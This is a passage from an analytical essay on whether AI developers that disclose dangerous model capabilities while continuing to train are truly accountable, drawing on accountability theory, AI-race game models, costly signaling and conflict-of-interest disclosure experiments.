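In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about public bodies in the European Union, but the definition applies to companies too.

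Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, since some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens includes them because he thinks the possibility of a sanction, even one the forum never uses, separates being held to account from the "non-committal provision of information". Transparency helps a forum by supplying facts, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone in particular will examine them.

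The consequences can include a veto, a hostile press conference or a ruined career, as well as fines. The forum does not have to impose them itself. Ombudsmen and audit offices can usually only expose a failure and recommend a remedy, and then parliament puts pressure on the minister. So an agency with two technical staff might still hold a developer to account if it can publish a damning verdict and a legislature will act on it. If the legislature routinely ignores the agency, the developer has disclosed information without being held to account.

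Voluntary disclosures may also not meet two other parts of the definition. The actor must be obliged to give the account, though Bovens allows that the obligation can be self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit. The account must also concern the actor's own conduct, whereas a capability report mostly describes a model. A developer could publish two hundred pages of test results without explaining why it decided to keep training.

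Bovens also separates accountability, which looks back at what somebody did, from control, which can direct their actions in advance. A court that could fine the company after an attack on a waterworks would make it accountable, and the prospect of a fine might make it more careful. But a fine comes too late for harms too large for anyone to compensate, so in those cases the recipient of the disclosure needs the power to block the dangerous step before the developer takes it.

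*Seeing without Knowing* (2018), by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, lists ten limits of transparency as a way of holding algorithmic systems to account. One is that transparency can be disconnected from power. Publicity often works by shaming people, so it achieves little against an organisation that can ignore the shame and that nobody can compel to act. If nothing changes, the public may become more cynical. Ananny and Crawford also warn that disclosure can leave individuals to find the information, interpret it and work out its significance themselves, which would be difficult for a water company's customers.

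Research on government reaches similar conclusions. Bloch-Wehba (2021), in *Transparency's AI Problem*, argues that American freedom-of-information laws have limited capacity to hold governments accountable for their use of algorithms, and proposes shifting towards involving the public in continuing oversight. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2016) on developing countries likewise warns that transparency does not automatically lead to accountability.

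### Four questions for a developer that discloses and continues

The following test, made for this discussion, combines ideas from Rubel and colleagues, Bovens, and Ananny and Crawford, none of whom proposes it.

1. Does the developer still own the decision in its own words?
2. Could the recipient have stopped it?
3. Did the developer seek or resist giving the recipient that power?
4. Would any answer have changed the developer's plans?

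Anyone can check whether a developer takes responsibility for its decision by reading what it published. The developer accounts for the decision if it writes "We decided to continue training, for these reasons", but not if it writes "Training continued following consultation with the relevant authorities", which omits who decided and why.

A company can't pass a law, so a recipient's inability to stop the work is not in itself evidence against the company. The company's response to that weakness is better evidence. It can support or oppose a bill. It can also give outsiders some power by contract, such as letting an independent evaluator delay the next stage of training. Such contracts matter most when a government does not want the power, because the company can sign them without the government's help.

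The question about plans is the hardest to answer because it concerns something that didn't happen. The best evidence is what the developer wrote down before it received any replies, such as which replies would lead to which pause and how long it would wait. The developer's conditions also matter, because a plan that would change only in response to an answer nobody can give is, in practice, fixed. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a global system for temporarily suspending frontier development, but only if no competitor used the suspension to get ahead. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up*, people widely regard that condition as nearly impossible to meet soon.

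The most important question is whether the developer owns the decision. A developer that openly claims its decision and gives its real reasons is not laundering it, whatever the answers to the other questions, though it may still be doing something very dangerous. The other questions help show whether the recipient has any share in the decision, and therefore whether the developer can attribute any of it to the recipient.

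### Two developers publish the same report

Two hypothetical developers, Harrow and Linden, have models that have learnt to write working attacks on water treatment plants. They publish identical sixty-page reports on the same morning and send them to the same understaffed agency. Only the covering letters and the companies' conduct differ.

Harrow says in its letter that it has shared its findings with the national authority, which has raised no objection. The authority has had the report for one day. Harrow's lobbyists spent the spring opposing a bill that would have let the authority delay training for ninety days. The company started training the model's successor the night before publication, and nobody there had discussed what to do if the authority asked for more time.

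In a signed letter, Linden's chief executive writes that the agency has no power to stop the company, and that she has decided to train the successor because she expects two rivals to have the same skill within six months and wants a stronger model to help repair software. She supports the bill. In the meantime, she has signed a contract that lets an outside evaluator delay the next stage of training for sixty days if the successor can carry out an attack without human help, or if the utilities show that they need longer for repairs. Linden will not start that stage until the evaluator has replied.

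The agency learns the same facts about the danger from both companies. But Harrow has made the agency's silence look like a decision, and the company resisted the one change that could have made that silence a real decision. Linden has told everyone who made the choice and why, so critics can challenge her reasoning. Her claim that repairs require a stronger model is open to such criticism, since the utilities could use the existing one.

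Linden's contract also has limits, since sixty days may be too short, the evaluator may want Linden to hire it again, and the contract doesn't protect anyone from Harrow. The test measures whether a developer remains answerable, but even one that is fully answerable can cause a disaster.

A third company might be harder to classify. It takes responsibility for its decision and campaigns loudly for a law that would let the agency stop it, but trains at full speed until the law passes. This isn't laundering in Rubel and colleagues' sense, because the company doesn't hide its role. But it also can't claim to have passed the decision to the public, because nobody else has the power to decide, and the company is using up the time in which somebody might gain that power.

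### The case for telling people anyway

Defenders of disclosure can answer that silence is worse. If critics treat every warning to a weak agency as laundering, companies will disclose less, and outsiders will be even less able to act. Bovens would at least agree that accountability requires openness. Even a powerless recipient may pass the news to somebody who can use it. This is a good argument for requiring disclosure, but supporters of a pause can accept it without conceding that disclosure is a substitute.

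A more ambitious reply is that disclosure can create the political will to grant powers to act. Legislatures rarely give an agency powers over a danger they have never heard of, so the agency might never get them if disclosure had to wait until it did. The Carnegie essay makes a similar point, valuing transparency and accountability because they make a society better able to change itself, without dictating what the changes should be.

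The evidence from autumn 2026 is mixed. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development and outside oversight, and other industry leaders backed the general direction. Two weeks later, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by the Los Angeles Times, described Democratic governors rushing to show that they took the warnings seriously. But President Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "hoax". Eleven weeks after the essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of an Axios article. That is too soon to judge a legislative campaign, but a developer can do a good deal of training in eleven weeks, which is the difficulty with relying on political will. If a law takes two years and the next model takes six months,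 the law will come too late for that model unless the developer waits.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and now runs an advocacy organisation, suspects that AI companies' public warnings can make action less likely. He told the Associated Press that the companies' talk serves to "dissipate and redirect this political will". People who hear a chief executive call for caution may conclude that somebody is already dealing with the problem.

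Defenders can also point out that laundering works by obscuring something, and it is hard to accuse a company of concealment when its chief executive tells everyone that its products could do great harm. Rubel and colleagues would partly agree. They clear Uber of laundering over another tactic, reminding drivers how close they were to their earnings goals, because the company said openly that it did this to keep them driving.

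People can be frank about a danger but vague about their own part in it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. This clearly admits that developers have agency. Societies' choices matter too, but a developer could easily rely on that point too much, since a society can't choose well about a model it has no power to stop. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, presses Amodei on Anthropic's own part. Anthropic describes its strategy as a "race to the top", in which its good practices spread to competitors. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, which induces others to race, and that it could spread good practices from second place.

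### Who gains from a warning

Many critics of the companies think the warnings serve a commercial purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI announced in early June 2026 that they had filed preliminary applications to sell shares to the public. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, told Daily Sabah that their talk of a possible slowdown "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing", meant to calm a public backlash. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the largest companies are shutting out smaller competitors and "using the safety as the reason". He expects investors and chipmakers to prefer whichever company seems safest, so a company can attract money by warning about its own product.

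David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to suit itself. He argues that audits and risk assessments are fixed costs that a large company with a single family of models can absorb but a firm making small custom models can't. Safety advocates answer that small models also carry risks, especially if users can download them and remove the safeguards.

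Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, thinks warnings about human extinction draw attention away from existing dangers, such as AI in weapons that are killing people.

The political scientist Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei may be sincere but objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei deplores. In a companion post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he writes that Amodei is very concerned but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". He also rejects Amodei's comparison of outside monitors at Anthropic to banking regulators, who have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. The monitors had no such backing, so the objection applies Bovens's point about consequences to a real proposal.

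Conrad Stosz raised a similar objection in September. He used to lead the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models that companies submit voluntarily. He objected that the companies were offering to set the terms of their own audits and choose the auditors, rather than asking for more oversight from the government body equipped to provide it. Stosz now works for an evaluation organisation that has tested these companies' models, so he has an interest in the answer, but he also questioned whether embedded evaluators, his own side of the business, would get enough access without losing their independence.

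In response, an Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had been calling for regulation for several years, a period that began before the share sale. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, partly answers Karpf and Stosz. He suggests that the government should have the authority to block training or releases, and that companies should wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he writes. He also reports that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of its next model's training by six weeks, and he claims that it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

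Sacks and Karpf can't both be right about the whole programme. Sacks fears that the government will get powers that happen to favour large companies, while Karpf complained that the proposed monitors had no government power behind them. Karpf's criticism applies more to the September proposals, and Sacks's applies more to the November ones.

A company can profit from a true warning, so a profit motive does not show whether the danger is real or whether the company is laundering responsibility. Motive matters mainly when a company cites its support for regulation as proof that it wants others to have the power to stop it. A company risks little by supporting a law that seems unlikely to pass, and it may even benefit from one that would burden smaller rivals more. Support for a rule that would have delayed the company's own next model is better evidence, and better still if the company follows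 the rule before anybody can enforce it. Anthropic's six-week delay is some evidence of this kind, though it is shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

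## Models of disclosure in a race

A developer that discloses a dangerous capability and keeps training usually argues that its rivals would continue even if it stopped. Economists and political scientists have examined this argument with simple mathematical models of races. The models show what must be true for the argument to hold, though they cannot predict what a particular company will do.

### Racing to the Precipice

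*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between zero and a maximum called µ. It then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.9, its AI works with probability 0.9 and causes a disaster with probability 0.1.

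A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and every team gets 0 after a disaster. If a rival wins and its AI works, the losers get 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three settings. With no information, the teams do not know anybody's capability, including their own. With private information, each team knows only its own. With public information, everyone knows everyone's. In each setting they look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

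| Enmity | Maximum capability (µ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Risk is always lowest when developers know nothing about capabilities, but real developers know a good deal about their own models, so the practical comparison is between keeping that information private and making it public.

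When each team knows only its own capability, a strong team can be careful because it will probably win anyway. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each team's best safety level is half its capability. Weak teams therefore take fewer precautions, but a weak team wins only if its rival is even weaker.

With public information, the leader's safety level depends on its lead. Suppose it leads by 0.1 and has chosen a safety level s. The runner-up can overtake by choosing a safety level just below s − 0.1, which gives it a payoff of about s − 0.1. If it holds back, its payoff is (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity. When the enmity is 1, that payoff is zero, so the runner-up will try to overtake as long as s is above 0.1, and the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.1 to stay ahead. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

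Suppose two strong teams have capabilities of 1.8 and 1.7, where µ is 2 and the enmity is 1. If each knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.9 and the chance of disaster is 10 per cent. If each also learns the other's capability, the leader lowers its safety level to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90 per cent. With capabilities of 1.1 and 0.1, the same information lowers the chance of disaster from 45 per cent to zero, because the leader sees that the other team cannot catch up.

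Lower enmity helps more when information is public, which is why the public and private settings switch order in the table. With µ at 1, halving the enmity reduces the chance of disaster from 67 to 42 per cent with public information, but only to 56 per cent with private information.

This result doesn't carry over directly to disclosures of surprising capabilities. In the race model, the teams learn who is ahead but nothing new about the danger, because they know from the start how much risk each safety level carries. The company with the water-plant code would reveal both its progress and a danger. It can partly separate the two, for example by sending the utilities a description of the flaw and a fix without revealing how it trained its AI system. The race model also leaves out utilities and governments, so it can't show the benefit of warning them.

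### When news of a rival's progress helps

In that model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) makes winning partly a matter of luck. It models two states, but its structure is otherwise similar. If k is a state's capability minus its safety level, the first state's chance of winning is exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)), where m sets how much a lead in k affects the result. When m is 0, each state has an even chance. When m is 6, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time, and one with a lead of 0.5 wins about 95 per cent of the time.

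In the main example, µ is 1.44 and the enmity is 0.9. Public information is then safer than private information if m is below about 6, and more dangerous if m is higher. When m is low, luck matters a lot and two close rivals gain little from cutting corners, so learning that they are close does less harm, while learning that the gap is wide is still beneficial.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with races from the Cold War. The Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, which showed the United States that it was slightly behind, and the Americans launched their own about four months later. In the same month Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He hoped to convince the Americans that they were too far behind to compete, but he offered no proof and they sped up. By 1961 the Americans had 40 intercontinental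 missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons without setting off a race. These cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, so they do not test it.

Nobody knows how much a lead in the race between frontier developers matters. A six-month lead could be very valuable if AI greatly speeds up AI research, but much less so if customers can easily switch to the newest model.

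### Rivals who watch each other

In both of these models everyone chooses once, so nobody can respond to a rival that slows down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change their speed of development at any time, from a complete pause up to a maximum. Safety research advances at a steady, slower rate. Once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

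Their results depend on the size of that risk. In one example, safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. The firms cannot sustain mutual restraint if the effective disaster rate is below 0.5. Above 1, constant racing stops being an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and restraint are both stable, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

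At a rate of 0.9, if the leader lets a determined racer catch up before racing again, it earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. Slowing down alone would therefore lose it about 1.5 per cent, although both firms would do better if both held back. Here a pause might well spread from one developer to the next, as Alaga and Schuett's scheme requires.

Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm whose rivals see its progress only when it launches an AI model can race unnoticed and keep the lead it builds up. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before launch, for instance through an outside evaluator such as METR, an organisation that tests frontier models. In their model, knowing about rivals helps because a firm can respond when another speeds up, which the teams in Armstrong and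 colleagues' model cannot do. Regular reports on internal progress are closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, while a single announcement just before a launch is closer to Armstrong and colleagues' model.

Faster news can also do harm, which is why Fudenberg and Koh (2026) call transparency "double-edged". Their paper, *Racing to Ruin*, considers firms that cannot restart once they stop. When the danger is high enough, each would stop if the other did, so if one stops and its rival sees this immediately, the rival stops too. If the news travels slowly, both may race until disaster. But if the firms also doubt each other's rationality, faster news can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first, which removes the equilibrium in which both stop early.

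In these models, firms hold back because a disaster would ruin them as well. This is plausible for a loss of control over AI, but not for the water-plant code. An attack on a waterworks would mostly hurt other people, and the developer would probably survive it, so it has little selfish reason to slow down unless courts or regulators make it pay. The same reasoning can apply to countries. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states for which the losses from superintelligence can exceed the gain from winning. When they do, self-interest can favour a moratorium.

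Firms may keep racing even when the danger is to themselves. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a certain market size, firms race to build artificial general intelligence although they expect to lose by achieving it. A warning would not stop these firms, because they already know about the danger. A leader might have more success by offering something in return for restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*, a country that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and in exchange the leader shares other discoveries with it.

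### Cheap talk and costly signals

A warning changes what people do only if they believe it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied cheap talk, messages that the sender can send without giving anything up and the recipient can't check. They showed that these messages become vaguer as the interests of sender and recipient diverge.

Suppose the severity of a danger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The agency wants its response to match the severity, while the developer wants a response 0.1 lower. If the agency believed exact figures, the developer would understate them. The developer can credibly convey only whether the severity is above or below 0.7. The agency then responds with the middle of the reported range, 0.85 or 0.35. At a severity of exactly 0.7, the developer wants a response of 0.6, which is halfway between those two,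 so it has no reason to prefer either message. If the developer wanted a response 0.25 lower, the agency could learn nothing from its reports. A developer might instead exaggerate, for the commercial reasons that critics suspect, and the same problem would arise in reverse.

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence explained why a demanding act can be more convincing than an easy one. Employers can't see which applicants are capable, but capable people find studying easier. If a qualification is hard enough, only they will think it worth getting, and employers can rely on it even if the course taught nothing useful. If the qualification took everyone the same effort, employers couldn't use it to identify capable applicants.

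A pause in training can be more believable than a report if it costs an honest developer less than a dishonest one. Suppose being believed is worth $20 million to a developer. Pausing costs it $30 million if it has invented the danger, but only $10 million if the danger is real, because the pause also reduces its exposure to lawsuits. Only a developer facing a real danger would then pause. But if a developer has no spare chips that month anyway, pausing costs it almost nothing, so outsiders learn very little from the pause.

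*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) applies this theory to states that compete for powerful AI and distinguishes four kinds of costly signal, all of which a developer could also use. A developer pays a sunk cost if it scraps a finished model, and instalment costs for each week it leaves its training computers idle. It pays a reducible cost if it spends money now that it can partly earn back later, for example on a secure data centre. It ties its hands if it signs a contract that costs it nothing unless it resumes development early, in which case it must pay a large penalty.

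A developer can also make a report credible by letting outsiders rerun its tests. But proof can have side effects. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* describes a 2026 game in which an AI can publicly prove that a defender is strong. The AI does so whenever the defender is strong, because the proof deters the attacker. The attacker therefore takes a lack of proof as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack, and on average the defender does worse than if no proof were possible. Water utilities could face a similar problem if secure plants published certificates after a warning and attackers concentrated on the rest.

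### The risk of looking alarmist

Some people think a developer that paused alone would lose credibility. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that a company that pauses while others continue could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. It might also lose influence, since governments are more likely to consult companies with leading models.

False alarms make this worse. Suppose one in ten pauses prevents a serious attack. The other nine would be unnecessary, and the tenth would look unnecessary too, because the attack never happened. After a few such pauses, officials might well ignore the company's next warning.

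This is a real drawback of pausing often. But a developer that repeatedly issues warnings without pausing has much the same problem, and people can also see that it was not worried enough to stop. Developers can limit the damage by having an outside evaluator confirm the finding and by saying at the start what would end the pause. Lost influence is also a much greater concern with a year's pause in training than with a launch delayed by a few weeks.

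### Rules that discourage testing

A developer can only disclose a capability, or pause because of it, if it finds the capability first. Suppose a new model has a 20 per cent chance of being able to write attack code, and thorough testing that costs $1 million would reveal this capability. If nobody finds the capability, the developer expects to lose $10 million from later attacks. If the developer finds it and warns utilities, it expects to lose $4 million. Pausing training and release would prevent those losses but cost $40 million.

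| Rule | Expected cost if the developer tests | Expected cost if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| It must disclose what it finds | $1.8 million | $2 million |
| It must pause if it finds the skill | $9 million | $2 million |
| It must pause if it finds the skill, and pays a penalty if outsiders find it first | $9 million | $12 million |

Under the disclosure rule, testing is slightly cheaper than not testing. When a finding leads to a pause, testing costs $7 million more than not testing, so a developer that cared only about money would not test, and there would be neither a warning nor a pause. Staff who test anyway may feel pressure to read a borderline result as negative. Holden Karnofsky has described related pressure inside Anthropic.

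The disclosure rule can have the same problem. If disclosing the skill also brought bad publicity that cost the developer $2 million, the expected cost of testing would rise to $2.2 million, and the developer would stop testing.

The penalty in the last row is $100 million, and outsiders find half of the skills that the developer missed. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes a similar penalty. If people find out that a developer ignored safety, which happens with some probability, nobody adopts its product and it earns nothing. A regulator could instead hold back every new model until an outside evaluator has tested it, so that skipping the tests would only prolong the wait.

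Some safety frameworks resemble the second row. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one under which development halts only if a model passes a critical capability threshold before the developer has specified its safeguards. The developer does not have to show that the safeguards are good enough. According to the review, a dangerous model could also exist for some time before anyone detects that it has passed the threshold.

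### An illustrative comparison

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a toy model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to distinguish detecting a danger from avoiding it. In this model, every developer has a safety range, the levels of capability it can handle safely. Evaluation shows when its models are about to leave that range, and restraint keeps them inside it. Disclosure could also lead others to reduce the danger.

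The numbers in this example are invented, only to show how the options compare. Without any action, the risk of a serious attack is 1 per cent. If the developer discloses the capability, there is a 0.3 probability that recipients act in time and halve the risk. Disclosure alone therefore leaves 0.85 per cent. The developer's own models account for 60 per cent of the risk. A full pause, covering training, internal use and release, removes that share, but rivals replace half of it, which leaves 0.70 per cent. If the two measures work independently, doing both leaves about 0.60 per cent (0.85 × 0.70).

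The effects may not be independent. If the pause convinces recipients that the warning is serious, the probability that they act might rise from 0.3 to 0.6, and pausing and warning together would leave 0.49 per cent. But if recipients could only have restricted the developer's own model, the pause has already done that and the warning adds little.

Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

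| Assumption | Disclosure alone | Pause alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.85% | 0.70% | 0.60% |
| The pause makes the warning credible | 0.85% | 0.70% | 0.49% |
| Recipients have no power to act | 1.00% | 0.70% | 0.70% |
| Recipients act in time with probability 0.8 | 0.60% | 0.70% | 0.42% |
| Rivals replace 90 per cent of the developer's share | 0.85% | 0.94% | 0.80% |
| The news raises the risk from rivals by half | 1.02% | 0.70% | 0.89% |

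With the other numbers unchanged, disclosure beats a pause if recipients are quick and capable enough to act in time with a probability above 0.6, or if rivals replace more than three quarters of the share the developer gives up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models two countries, gives some reason to doubt that rivals would replace so much so quickly. In its model, less knowledge spreads to a follower as it approaches a paused leader, so the follower eventually catches up but takes longer than its distance behind would suggest.

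A pause that stops only training does not remove the risk from the model the developer already has. If that model accounts for half of the developer's share of the risk, the total risk is 0.85 per cent, the same as for disclosure.

The comparison leaves out the medicines and other benefits a pause would delay, and what people would do with the extra time. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of models for safety research before the next one replaces it.

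Disclosure can be worse than saying nothing if rivals speed up when they hear the news. With these numbers, this happens once the news raises the risk from rivals by more than about 44 per cent. The likelihood of such an increase may depend on how hostile the rivals are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a moderately hostile country that is behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader, while a highly hostile one may cut corners sooner. Only the observed reactions of AI developers can show how large the effect is among them.

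If rivals do speed up, the developer would do better to pause without announcing why. That leaves a risk of 0.70 per cent, compared with 0.89 per cent if it pauses and publishes its reasons, or 0.74 per cent if the pause also makes the published warning credible. It could still warn the utilities and the agency in confidence, since they need to know about the flaw and rivals do not. But a frontier developer can't easily hide a long pause, and rivals who notice one may guess the reason.

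## Experiments and field studies of disclosure

Anyone who models an AI race has to assume how people will react to a warning. Psychologists and economists have measured some of these reactions, though apparently nobody has run an experiment of this kind on a frontier developer. The evidence comes from studies of students guessing the value of coins in a jar, bystanders overhearing an emergency, and companies required to disclose their pollution, the condition of their kitchens, or flaws in their software.

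### Advisers who have given a warning

People can become less careful after giving a warning, because doing something decent, such as admitting a conflict of interest, makes them feel freer to behave selfishly. Psychologists call this moral licensing. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all policies on conflicts of interest involve disclosure, so moral licensing could weaken many of them.

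In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) looked for this effect with 147 students and six jars of coins. Some students were advisers, who examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. The rest were estimators, who saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and wrote down a guess of its value. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Some estimators paired with advisers who gained from high guesses saw a note disclosing this in large bold type under the suggestion, while others got no warning.

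The jars held $18.16 on average. Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives these averages for the three groups:

| | No conflict of interest | Conflict, estimator not told | Conflict, estimator told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus the adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
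| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Estimators who saw the note trusted the advice less, but their extra caution lowered their guesses by less than $2.50 a jar, while the advisers' suggestions had risen by $4. Their average guess was only two cents below the true average because most people in the experiment undervalued the jars, which by chance offset the inflated advice. Their individual guesses were further from the truth than those in either of the other groups. Their pay also fell, though the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

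Cain gives two reasons why advisers might exaggerate more after disclosure. One is moral licensing, since an adviser may feel that the client has been warned and can look after himself. An adviser may also inflate the advice strategically, expecting the client to discount it. The two are hard to separate in the coin-jar results, and only licensing would be a reason to expect a developer to take less care after disclosing a danger. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports further experiments on both mechanisms.

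In a second experiment, people had more information. Cain had 261 people estimate the sale prices of four houses near the university from a photograph, a map and details such as the number of bedrooms. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four houses, which gave the adviser a reputation to protect, and advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. Advisers with no conflict suggested about $204,500 on average. Those with an undisclosed conflict suggested $236,137, and those who disclosed their conflict suggested $255,394.

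Sunita Sah later repeated the house-price experiment and again found that disclosure made advisers more biased. Like Cain and colleagues, she found little or no effect on how people used the advice, but when she combined the two sets of results, people who received a disclosure ended up with less money. The evidence that disclosure hurts clients is therefore weaker than the evidence that it biases advisers.

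Other experiments had different results. One, in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, recorded how advisers expected people to react to disclosure, to separate strategic motives from moral ones. The advisers did not expect a drastic reaction, and they found deception no more acceptable after a disclosure than without one. This is direct evidence against moral licensing, at least in that setting. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure reminds advisers of their profession's norms, so it lowers bias if the norm is to put clients first and raises it if advisers are expected to look after themselves.

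Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that many of the favourable experiments made lying too easy to spot. In some, advisers knew a narrow range that contained the right answer, so any suggestion outside it was plainly a lie. In one, the software automatically punished every liar as soon as a client asked for sanctions. Real advisers rarely know the right answer, so they can favour their own interests while sincerely believing they are fair. Cain is defending his own results, but the point seems right for frontier developers. Nobody knows exactly how dangerous the water-plant code is or how much a pause would help. A company that would lose money from a pause can easily reach an honest estimate that favours carrying on.

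Disclosing a conflict of interest also differs from disclosing a dangerous capability, because the adviser admits something about himself, while the developer mostly describes its model. Both may then feel that the audience can take care of itself, which is the feeling behind moral licensing, but no experiment has tested whether a company takes fewer precautions after reporting a danger. Cain and Banker's simplest worry, that reliance on disclosure may replace efforts to remove the underlying problem, applies more easily to AI. They think this substitution could matter more than any of the psychological effects.

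### Disclosure before the choice

Disclosure works much better when people can still avoid having something bad to disclose. Sah and Loewenstein showed this in *Nothing to Declare* (2014), using a grid of 900 dots, some of them filled in. Advisers knew how many were filled, but their clients saw only nine dots. Clients earned $5 if they guessed the number of filled dots to within 10, while advisers earned the most if their client guessed at least 100 too high.

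In the first experiment, with 97 pairs, advisers could not avoid this conflict, and disclosure backfired, as it had with the coin jars. They overstated the number by 92 dots on average if the client knew how they were paid, and by 29 if the client did not. In the second, with 101 pairs, advisers could choose to be paid for accuracy instead. When nobody would find out, 63 per cent took the conflicted pay, compared with 33 per cent when they had to disclose their choice. With disclosure, the average overstatement fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of clients who guessed correctly rose from 14 to 35 per cent.

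Advisers who turned down the conflict earned less on average, and most of them gave ethical reasons. Those who accepted and disclosed it did not exaggerate significantly more than those who accepted it in secret. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that licensing may depend on people being able to tell themselves they had no choice, which is harder after choosing the conflicted option.

A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, added a group who could choose whether to disclose, and whose clients were told if they chose not to. In this group, 23 per cent of advisers took the pay that created a conflict of interest, compared with 39 per cent when there was no disclosure and 16 per cent when disclosure was compulsory. Voluntary disclosure therefore worked nearly as well as compulsory disclosure, but only in a setting where clients were told about an adviser's silence. If a frontier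 developer keeps quiet about a surprising capability, outsiders usually don't know that there was anything to report.

A developer can't undo its discovery of a surprising capability, but it can still choose whether to keep training, and that decision resembles the choice of pay. If it knew it would have to publish the decision and its reasons on a fixed date, it might pause more often than if it only had to publish test results. This is a guess based on games in which people gave up a few dollars to look honest. A pause in training might cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars, and it is far from clear that the prospect of embarrassment would be enough to make it pause.

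Concern for reputation also depends on whether the people affected are customers. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, studied advisers who cared about their reputations and argue that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. An unhappy client can go to another adviser. The households that depend on a waterworks are not an AI developer's customers, so they have no business to take elsewhere.

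### When several people hear the same warning

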